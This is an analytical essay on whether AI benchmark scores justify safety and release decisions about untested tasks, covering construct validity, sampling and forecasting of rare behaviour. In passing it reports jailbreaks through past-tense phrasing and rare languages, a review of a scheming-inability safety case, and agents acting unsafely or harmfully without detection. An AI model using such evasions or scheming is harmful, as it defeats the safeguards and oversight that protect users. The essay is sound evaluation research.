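# Why safety and deployment decisions about AI need inferences beyond the tasks tested

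## What a test score records and two ways to read it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to test and compare AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, describes how people treat benchmark scores as compact summaries of what a model can do and how safe it is, and let them influence decisions about adopting it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society at large.

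People who make safety and deployment decisions about AI rarely care about the test questions themselves. They want to know how the system will behave later, with other users, on tasks nobody has tried it on. Benchmarks were not originally used for that purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka 2025, accepted by Philosophy of Science in August 2026) traces the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. After years of unmet promises about machine intelligence, DARPA began in the late 1980s to fund work on concrete problems with public data, and it scored the results on data that the builders had not seen. The aim was to avoid grand claims about general intelligence. Researchers are now making such claims again about language models, and they base them on benchmark scores.

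### One score and the claims people build on it

Suppose a developer gives a language model a hundred multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, such as which reagent to add next, why a cell culture died, or what to change when an experiment fails twice. Each question is an item, meaning a single question or exercise in a test. The model answers 70 correctly.

The record of that test is quite thin. One version of one model, with particular instructions and particular tools (or none), gave the expected answer to these 70 items and some other response to those 30. People then say things like this, each claim wider than the one before:

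- The model would get about 70 percent of further questions from the same source right.
- It would do about as well on other tests of laboratory knowledge, for instance ones with open answers.
- It is fairly good at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work.
- It could help an untrained person through a dangerous procedure.
- It is not safe to release without restrictions.

If the score had been 20, the same steps would have led to the opposite conclusion, "it is safe to release", and each step would have needed just as much support. The score stays the same from step to step, but the amount a person has to add to it changes.

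Salaudeen and colleagues use a similar case from mathematics, in which a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commentator concludes that it is proficient at competition algebra, and another that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues accept the result as reasonable evidence for a neighboring claim, such as that the system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. They find the claim about human-level reasoning much weaker, because such reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about either. Their rule is that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

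### Constructs, capabilities and propensities

Several of the claims on the ladder mention something that no one can observe directly, which psychologists call a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". One of their examples, the ability to plan experiments, would fit the laboratory case well. For AI systems, the usual examples are reasoning and skill at hacking. Accuracy on the questions in a given textbook is not a construct, because anyone with the textbook can measure it.

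A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a stricter definition from the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because it is far from clear what trying means for a language model. The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it successfully on some occasion), and a test score records performance.

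A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. Suppose that 12 of the model's 30 misses were refusals to answer questions about growing viruses, which the scoring rule counted as errors. Then the score of 70 depends on both what the model knows and how willing it is to answer, and a user who got around the refusals might get as many as 82 correct answers.

Refusal is only one propensity that can change a score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced tests for four others, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on the propensity it requires. Testers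 don't treat ability this way, because more ability never hurts on an ordinary item, whereas a model can be too cautious or too rash for a task.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a system could contribute to serious harm, for example in biology or computer intrusion. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review commissioned by the UK government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists such evaluations as a risk management practice, alongside threat modeling and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The same hundred laboratory questions could serve as one of these evaluations or help a research institute that wants to buy a laboratory assistant. The institute would worry about overrating the model, while the safety team would worry about underrating it.

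There are two ways to read the 70. On a task-level reading, it records only how the system did on the tested tasks under the tested conditions. On a construct-level reading, it is evidence of an attribute, such as skill at laboratory work, that will also affect how the system does on tasks outside the test. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) comes close to a task-level reading when it argues that its scores reflect observed performance rather than underlying competence, yet the "understanding" in its title is a construct. Even people who have thought about the distinction can easily slip from one reading to the other. Whether the task-level reading is enough for a release decision depends on what that decision assumes about untested tasks.

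### What it takes to show that a test measures a construct

Cronbach and Meehl asked how an investigator could defend the claim that a test measures something unobservable. In their made-up example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the investigator only wants to predict sweating. But if he claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, he has to consider other explanations, such as that the test measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat at bad marks.

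The investigator needs other evidence to choose between the two explanations. In the example, test X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. It depends on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of lawlike relations that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. An investigator who cannot state any of these relations has not said what he claims to measure.

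They distinguish this from content validity, which a tester establishes by defining a universe of items and sampling it systematically. If the claim about the laboratory model concerns a bank of 5,000 questions, a fair sample of a hundred provides most of the support it needs. If the claim concerns skill at laboratory work, the investigator needs other evidence, because answering written questions is not the same as having that skill. He would expect models with higher scores to be better at diagnosing real failed experiments. He would not expect the scores to track success at multiple-choice history exams more closely than success at laboratory work. He would also have to address more ordinary explanations for the score of 70, such as that the questions are on the web and the model has memorized them.

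*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that "few, if any" AI benchmarks have had their construct validity tested. It also found cases in which benchmarks with a similar format or scoring scheme correlated more strongly with each other than with benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept. This is roughly the history-exam result, and it is a reason to doubt that a benchmark measures what its label says.

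It is also unclear whether constructs that psychologists devised for people apply to language models. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks that Cronbach and Meehl's approach is the best available, partly because it makes few metaphysical assumptions. It requires only that the measured relations fit the theory. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's rival account requires that the construct exist and cause the scores, and Freiesleben finds it hard to say what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning in that sense. Freiesleben grants that the network of relations for language models may differ from the human one.

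### Validity as a property of claims

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane (2013) of the Educational Testing Service argues that it is a mistake to call a test valid or invalid. Validity belongs to an interpretation or use of the scores, and the same test can support one interpretation well and another badly. Someone defending a claim based on a score has to set out the steps and assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion, then examine whether evidence supports each of them. Kane uses "validity argument" strictly for the second step, but here it covers both, meaning the stated chain of assumptions and evidence that leads from a score to a conclusion or a use.

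Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this to machine learning and compress the logic into one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

F is the set of models someone has tested, M(F) is the measurement, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference. The measurement plus the assumptions yields the inference. In the laboratory case, M(F) is the score of 70 out of 100, and anything that claims further along the ladder add to that score comes from A.

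They then divide the reasoning from score to decision into steps, so that researchers can state general conditions for each step and reuse them. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough in a given case.

| Link | The step | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | From performance on the tested items to expected performance on further items from the same source | The items are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
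| Extrapolation | From this benchmark to other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualization | From performance across benchmarks to the task as people understand it | The test problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | From performance on the task to a rule for acting on the score | The rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no bad systemic effects compared with other rules |

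Generalization is the inference from a 70 percent score on the hundred items to a similar score on the rest of the question bank. It fails if the model saw the questions in training, or if the developer picked the hundred by hand because they looked interesting. Sampling statistics can be used to calculate how precisely a hundred items estimate the true rate. Even when the inference holds, it only supports a prediction about more questions of the same kind.

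Extrapolation means changing the question bank, so that another team writes the questions or the model has to answer in its own words. Image recognition provides good evidence of how this can affect scores. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, long served as the field's measure of progress. When researchers rebuilt the collection by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore weaken the claim about absolute accuracy and keep the one about rankings. This fits Kane's approach, in which a claim is narrowed when a condition fails, until the evidence supports it. The narrower claim may be of little use for a safety decision, though, because knowing that one model beats another at laboratory questions doesn't show whether either is good enough to help someone do harm.

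Conceptualization is the step from benchmarks to laboratory work itself. It raises mostly conceptual questions, such as whether choosing among four options describes what a person does at a bench, whether the items cover the range of the work or mainly the part that is easy to write questions about, and whether one point per item reflects success when a single wrong temperature can spoil a week's cultures. A metric can also give full credit to a mostly wrong answer. The ImageNet challenge counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, so a model that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" to a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full marks.

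These conditions suit a task that people can describe, such as sorting photographs or troubleshooting a protocol. For a latent construct like laboratory skill or reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane and also ask for a theory that explains the construct and its relation to other constructs, and for test data that sample the measurable attributes the theory connects to it. They doubt that anyone has such a theory for language models yet. Interpreting the 70 as a measure of a construct therefore requires more support than the table alone suggests.

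The decision link adds a rule, such as releasing the model without extra safeguards if it scores below 80. To defend this rule, the developer has to show that the cutoff reflects the stakes, since releasing a model that can guide someone to a pathogen is far worse than delaying a harmless one. The rule would raise a fairness problem if, for instance, the safeguards for scores of 80 or more opened biology answers only to people with a university login, shutting out competent workers elsewhere. It would have a systemic effect if developers started training models to miss this kind of question, which would lower the score but might leave the skill in place.

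Kane insists that support for an interpretation does not transfer to a use built on it, and that rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation. The score of 70 could be sound evidence of laboratory knowledge even if the rule of 80 is a poor one. Safety is especially hard to fit at the end of this chain, which Freiesleben and Zezulka developed for models that make predictions, where performance on the task is most of what a user wants to know. Whether a language model is safe to release also depends on its propensities, the safeguards around it, and who will use it for what, none of which a test of a hundred laboratory questions measures.

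Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare the inference from a test score to a bridge with several spans. One failing span can bring down the inference even if the others hold, so researchers should look for the weakest. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that evidence for one use of a score does not justify the next use. It cites a comparison in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires written for people, and then by their behavior on corresponding tasks. The questionnaire ranking did not predict the behavioral ranking, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions.

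## Why a release decision makes a claim about untested tasks

Suppose the developer of the laboratory model has to decide whether to release it. The model answered 70 of the hundred questions correctly, but that shows only how it did on those questions. The developer is deciding whether to release a model that other people will use for other tasks.

### The argument

The case against stopping at a task-level reading has three premises and a conclusion:

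1. Whether it is safe to release a system depends on what the system, and the people who use it, will do after release.
2. Nearly all of that will involve tasks or conditions that differ from the ones in the test.
3. On a strict task-level reading, a score supports no conclusion about tasks or conditions outside the test.
4. So on that reading, the score has no bearing on nearly everything that the decision depends on.

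Real decisions support the first premise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that highly consequential decisions by companies and governments about releasing models "partially rely" on benchmarks and other evaluations. They report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were worried about what novices might do later, and they used the test results as evidence about that. The word "partially" leaves room for other motives, such as keeping up with a rival's release, but premise 1 covers only the part of the decision that concerns safety.

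There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it infeasible to evaluate a system on every possible input or under every deployment condition. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and no test covers everything that many people will ask. Small differences in wording can matter too. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Conditions in deployment can also differ from those in testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists tools, users, permissions and incentives that benchmarks may leave out, and adds that a developer may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions the deployed system has. The developer of the laboratory model, for example, might test it without tools and then sell it with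 web search and access to a reagent supplier.

The third premise just states what "strict" means. A slightly looser reading would let the score support a prediction about how the same version of the model would answer the same hundred questions, asked in the same way. That prediction would help the developer if customers were going to ask only those questions.

The strict reading rules out grounds for alarm as well as grounds for reassurance, although people tend to think of it as the cautious one. If the model had scored 95 on questions about growing viruses, a safety team that held to the strict reading could not cite the result as a reason for safeguards. A developer who dismisses a worrying score because "it's only a benchmark" and then cites a comforting one is applying the strict reading to the first score but not to the second.

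A release decision can rely on an inference about untested tasks even if the person making the decision believes nothing about those tasks. Suppose a company policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 80 or more. An employee can apply the policy without making any inference, but whoever wrote it chose that test and that cutoff because they expected the scores to correlate with something outside the test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about people who regard benchmarks as quick engineering aids and not as measurements. They don't object to the practice, but they think it already commits its users to assumptions about which differences in scores are meaningful and which are noise.

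### The case for reading scores narrowly

Authors who defend the strict reading outright are hard to find, but one can build a good case for it from the work of people who urge caution.

Claims that go beyond the tasks tested have often turned out wrong. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly answered 65 percent of the publicly available physics questions but only 26 percent of freshly generated ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (made-up statements) because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make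 errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so inferring similar reliability from the scores would have been a mistake.

A second reason for caution is that benchmarks' names misdescribe what they sample. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

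If a test such as GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, measured progress toward a general ability, Raji and colleagues would expect its makers to have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. Instead, the tasks look more like ones that teams assembled from whatever was easily available. ImageNet's contents can also differ from its description. One of its creators called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", yet the organizers of the ImageNet competition included 90 classes of dog breeds to make it harder, as Freiesleben and Zezulka mention. Raji and colleagues think that people can compare a test with a practical job such as speech recognition, but that the comparison fails when the supposed job is "visual understanding".

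Even a well-made test whose name doesn't overstate what it measures may not support further conclusions drawn from its results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biochemistry, the Western blot, which shows how much of a given protein a sample contains. If treated cells contain less of the protein than untreated ones, the treatment may have suppressed production, or the cells may be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. The measurement is sound, but researchers need another experiment to tell which explanation is correct.

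Batalis, who writes with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees the same gap in AI tests for biological risk. A model's ability to find errors that testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why an experiment failed, although the two skills may overlap. She also asks readers to name the capital of Laos, first without options and then from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test knowledge of geography, but a right answer to the second is weaker evidence of it.

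The case for reporting only test results is reasonable. A developer who reports only that the model answered 70 of 100 questions will never have to withdraw the statement, whereas wider claims have often turned out to be wrong. Readers can also check a statement about specific tasks against the test's records, which they can't do with a claim about "laboratory skill".

But none of these authors concludes that scores tell us nothing about other tasks. Raji and colleagues say they do not deny that benchmarks are useful. Batalis says she is not criticizing evaluations, and thinks that people who distinguish measurements from inferences will be better at choosing the next test. Fodor calls a high score meaningless "unless we have reason to believe" that it is a good guide to related real-world tasks. He thinks such reasons are rare, but his condition allows the inference when we have one. *A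 Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* interprets its scores as performance, not competence, but it also describes benchmarks as evidence about performance in a defined domain, which is wider than the items in the test.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, come closest to the strict reading. They want deployment decisions to rest on tests of the particular job instead of general metrics. Their example is the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger fish and solves a laboratory puzzle about which food to take first faster than chimpanzees do. They remark that an artificial wrasse would be ready for the reef once it cleaned larger fish well, whether or not it could do school mathematics. Yet they also call for a new discipline that builds benchmarks to predict how systems perform in deployment, and the strict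 reading rules out such predictions about untested cases.

So the case for caution supports a rule that reports should state the task-level result first and give evidence for any claim beyond it. This rule is compatible with the argument about release decisions.

### Needing an inference and being entitled to one

Anyone who uses a score in a release decision therefore needs an inference to untested tasks, but this need does not make any particular inference a good one. A developer may badly need to know whether its model can help a novice grow a virus and still have a test that provides almost no evidence about it.

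*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared eight AI agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Suppose a company wants to predict what such an agent will do at a risky moment but has only its score on ordinary phone tasks. Across the eight agents, that score correlated strongly (0.906) with whether an agent did anything relevant at such moments, but only weakly (0.239) with whether its relevant actions were safe, which a safety team would care about more. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same ordinary score, 53.0 and 52.8 percent, but when they took a relevant action, Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely 88.0 percent of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 only 31.4 percent. Eight agents are too few for precise correlations, but the contrast is large.

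Outside reviewers raised a similar problem with a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one claimed that the model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes three counter-cases that challenge the most important parts of the argument. One argues that DeepMind's tests did not justify its claim that the model lacked basic situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the best humans. The tests recorded behavior only on specific tasks, so DeepMind could not make its safety case without inferring from that behavior that the model lacked these capabilities. The suite for situational awareness was also narrow,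 and the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested.

The test results cannot settle the matter by themselves, as a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. That fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they are all "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

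*When benchmark inferences do not compose* applies this to a legal benchmark. A high score could mean that a model is "good at legal reasoning", "good at answering questions about a text that the tester supplies", or "good at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions imply the same results on every item in the benchmark, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current case law. To choose between them, a tester has to change the condition that may explain the score, as Batalis does when she takes away the four options, or try some of the cases that the decision is about. Adding more items of the same kind would not help.

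Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements a test must meet before a developer can draw inferences beyond it. The test has to be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. Its inputs have to represent what the system will meet in deployment. And success has to carry over to material outside the test, so that passing reflects something about the system's safety and not just practice at passing. Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and compares them to drug trials. Early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and failures such as thalidomide followed. Medicine then kept its trials but limited the claims each could support according to its power to detect harm.

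### Claims about similar tasks and claims about ability

The argument requires extrapolating to other tasks or conditions, but it does not require a construct, meaning a hidden attribute such as laboratory skill. A person can predict how a model will do on new tasks without believing that the model has such an attribute.

Suppose the developer has records for ten earlier models that took both the multiple-choice test and a version in which they had to write out their answers. Those that scored around 70 on the first scored between 50 and 60 on the second. The developer might now make either of two claims about the new model:

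- It will probably score between 50 and 60 when it has to write out its answers.
- It is fairly skilled at laboratory work.

The first claim needs the records and some reason to think the new model resembles the old ones, while the second needs all the further evidence that a construct requires. Both go beyond the test, so the strict task-level reading excludes them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes the general point that a score can predict one limited outcome even if nobody can interpret it as a measure of a single capability.

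Evidence that a score predicts other results can also conflict with evidence that it measures a distinct attribute. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used frontier models' scores on twelve benchmarks to test whether economic benchmarks measure anything that a single general score misses. It analyzed the structure of the scores for signs of separate capabilities, then tested whether a representation with several capabilities better predicted results on a held-out benchmark. The two methods led to opposite conclusions.

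Jo and Wilson think that a claim about capability also presupposes a theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators adopt one without noticing. The usual choice is classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory treats an observed score as the true score plus error, and ability as the average result over the questions. In item response theory, ability is a hidden quantity that affects the chance of a correct answer by an amount that depends on the question. Two models that both scored 70 can then have different abilities because they missed different questions. Both theories come from the study of people and treat mistakes as random. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for language models, since a change in wording or settings can shift their results systematically.

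Jo and Wilson discuss the option of dropping constructs and asking only whether benchmarks predict outcomes such as safety incidents or user satisfaction. They agree that real-world prediction is the final test, but they think an explicit account of capability makes it clearer what a benchmark is predicting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that if evaluators could justify a construct, they could explain how a model succeeds at certain tasks and predict whether it will succeed at related new ones.

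The value of a narrow claim about what a model can do depends on how open-ended the release is. If one research institute wants the model for one kind of protocol, a narrow claim may cover nearly everything its staff will do with it. If the developer plans to offer the model to the public, nobody can list the tasks in advance, let alone collect earlier models' results on each. The developer then has to assume something more general about what the model can do, or accept that its evidence doesn't cover most uses.

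Narrow predictions also assume that new models will behave like old ones, which can stop being true when developers change how they build models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single underlying dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and 2024. The figure fell to 64 percent once the analysis included models that reason at length before they answer. A forecast based on the earlier pattern could have failed for these models even if it made no claim about hidden abilities.

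### Three ways to avoid the inference

Some policies seem to let a developer decide without extrapolating from a benchmark. The main ones are testing the real task, relying on monitoring after release, and restricting systems by default.

Saxon and colleagues recommend testing the real task, which is a large improvement where it is possible. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes an invented law firm that tries out a research assistant on a sample of its own requests and has its own lawyers check the drafts. The firm no longer needs to know whether the developer's benchmark predicts anything, because it has direct evidence. The results support using the assistant for requests about termination clauses but not for those about reasonable notice.

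Even so, the firm assumes that next month's requests will resemble the sample and that its lawyers will keep checking as carefully as they did in the trial. It has no evidence about the next version of the software, so it would have to freeze the current one or test again after each update. It also has to examine the steps the software takes as well as the finished memo. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that when testers score only the outcome, an agent can do well while taking harmful or costly steps that nobody detects.

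For the worst harms, developers may be unable to test the real task. Bengio and colleagues point out that some tests of dangerous capabilities might require evaluators to prompt a model to take part in dangerous activities, including parts of weapons development. Developers then use a safer or cheaper proxy task and have to infer from the results how the model would perform on the real one.

Rare harms are hard to measure even when the task is safe to run. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations or one of every 2,000, and it runs 520 trials without seeing any harm. By Kaur's calculation, this clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would be about one-fourteenth as likely at the higher rate,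 which would be good evidence for the lower one.

Monitoring lets a developer observe how a system behaves instead of predicting it, but only once people have the system. The developer therefore has no monitoring data when it decides whether to let the first users in. A gradual release lowers the stakes of that decision, but it adds the assumption that the first thousand users will do much the same things as the next million. The developer also has to assume that harm will be visible, will show up early, and can be put right.

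Those assumptions are reasonable for something like bad advice about reagents, where customers will complain and the developer can correct the model. They are much less reasonable for help with a pathogen, where the developer may not learn of the problem until it is too late. Bengio and colleagues also report that incident reporting and monitoring are lacking, that fixes after deployment disrupt operations, and that current measures have limited effect. Misuse of open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, is even harder to prevent or trace because people can copy and modify them outside any controlled environment.

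Restricting by default comes closest to avoiding the inference, because a developer that never releases anything doesn't have to predict what its systems would do in other people's hands. But it still has to judge what everyone else loses, because it is assuming that uses nobody has tried yet, in medicine or research for example, are worth less than the harm it prevents.

A milder policy is to release every capable model with strong safeguards, or only to users the developer has vetted. The developer must then assume that the vetted users won't misuse the model, or that the safeguards will hold against requests nobody has tested. Bengio and colleagues note that people can sometimes get around safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in the model's training data. The developer must also decide which systems, such as spelling checkers, are weak enough to exempt, and that requires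 judging what they could do outside the tests.

The companies that added safeguards in 2025 only had to establish that they had not ruled out their models helping a novice build a weapon. They did not have to show that the models could. If they later want to remove the safeguards, they will have to make the inference they postponed, from test results to what novices could do with the models.

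## From the tested items to the domain they were drawn from

The smallest inference from a score is to more items of the same kind. The laboratory model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its developer wants to know what share of the whole bank of 5,000 it would get right. Statisticians understand this step better than any later one, but it depends on conditions that safety tests often fail to meet.

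### Empirical and expected error

Freiesleben and Zezulka start from the empirical error, which is the average error on the tested items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of items, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its correct answer. The scoring rule ℓ gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the laboratory model's 30 misses make an empirical error of 0.30. The developer would rather know the expected error:

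R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This is the average error over every question the source could supply, where X and Y are a question and its answer drawn at random from that source. The developer can't observe this average without testing the model on the whole bank.

The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the three conditions for generalization hold: the items are independent of the model, they are independent random draws from a single source, and there are enough of them.

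How many items are enough depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If a model answers 70 of 100 items correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 79 percent. That is narrow enough to distinguish a competent model from a very weak one, but too wide to determine whether the true rate is above or below 75 percent. With 10,000 items at the same accuracy, the margin would shrink to about one point either way.

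Some dependence between a model and the test items is tolerable. Researchers may build later models with earlier test scores in mind, and Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that this can widen the margin of error without ruining the estimate. Memorized questions do more damage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

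Random sampling is harder to check, and Freiesleben and Zezulka say that nobody can test this condition directly. A hundred results look much the same whether someone drew the questions at random or picked them by hand.

### Why safety tests seldom sample at random

To draw items at random, a tester needs a list of every item in the domain, or a procedure that could produce any of them. The bank of 5,000 questions is such a list. No one has a list for dangerous tasks, which would have to include everything a person might need help with while growing a virus, or every step an intruder might take inside a company's network, and would go out of date as techniques changed. So experts write the items from their own knowledge of the field.

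Test questions written by a group of experts are a sample of what those experts thought of. The developer can still calculate a margin of error, but at best it describes how the model would do on more questions by the same people. Another team might have written harder questions or asked about different steps, and adding more questions from the first team would not reveal the difference. The questions may also overlap, so that ten about one protocol can be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

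A team that writes items by hand can pick the steps where beginners most often fail, and it will learn more about those steps than it would from a random sample. But the resulting score is not an estimate of the success rate in any wider domain.

Random sampling is uncommon in AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1 percent used any random sampling, while 43.3 percent included new items their makers wrote by hand. To compare results, 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures are approximate, since most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people coded. The review doesn't report separately on dangerous capability evaluations, and it may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

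Bean and colleagues give an example of how a source can bias a test for reasons unrelated to AI. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle more with large numbers. A random sample of AIME questions would therefore give a fair estimate of how well a model does on the AIME but overestimate how well it handles arithmetic.

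### What fifty failures rule out

Small samples are most misleading when the model never succeeds. Suppose testers ask a model for a working plan for some dangerous procedure, in 50 independent trials, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

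The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 50 trials it gives 6 percent, close to the exact figure of 5.8 percent. Fifty straight failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in twenty. If the true rate is 1 percent, testers will see no successes in 50 trials about 60 percent of the time.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
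|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero, but the number of attempts after release can be enormous. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Very few of those queries will concern dangerous procedures, but the people who send them can try again. At a success rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts raise it to 95 percent. Retrying helps a novice less if he can't tell which plans would work.

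The 520 clean trials in Kaur's example lower the bound to about 0.6 percent, which is still well above both rates the company wanted to tell apart.

It matters a good deal whether the trials are independent. If the 50 trials were ten attempts at each of five tasks, they would provide much evidence about those five tasks but little about the domain. Even if the testers had drawn the five tasks at random, the upper bound on the share of tasks in the domain that the model can do would be 45 percent. The bound also applies only to the model as the testers set it up, so better prompting or tools could raise the success rate.

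### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Recording only success or failure loses information, because some failures are closer to success than others. A model that refuses a request once may comply on one of the next thousand tries. Jones and colleagues use that information to forecast behavior that never appears in the test.

For each query in the test, they estimate the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior, which they call the elicitation probability. They then look at the highest values. A test with 1,000 queries shows roughly what the worst query in a hundred or in a thousand looks like, but the developer may need to know about the worst in 100,000. To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

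ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a straight line in the upper tail of these scores. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. From the forecast scores they can also estimate the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each of n queries once:

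1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad response can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad response, the chance of getting at least one would be 63 percent.

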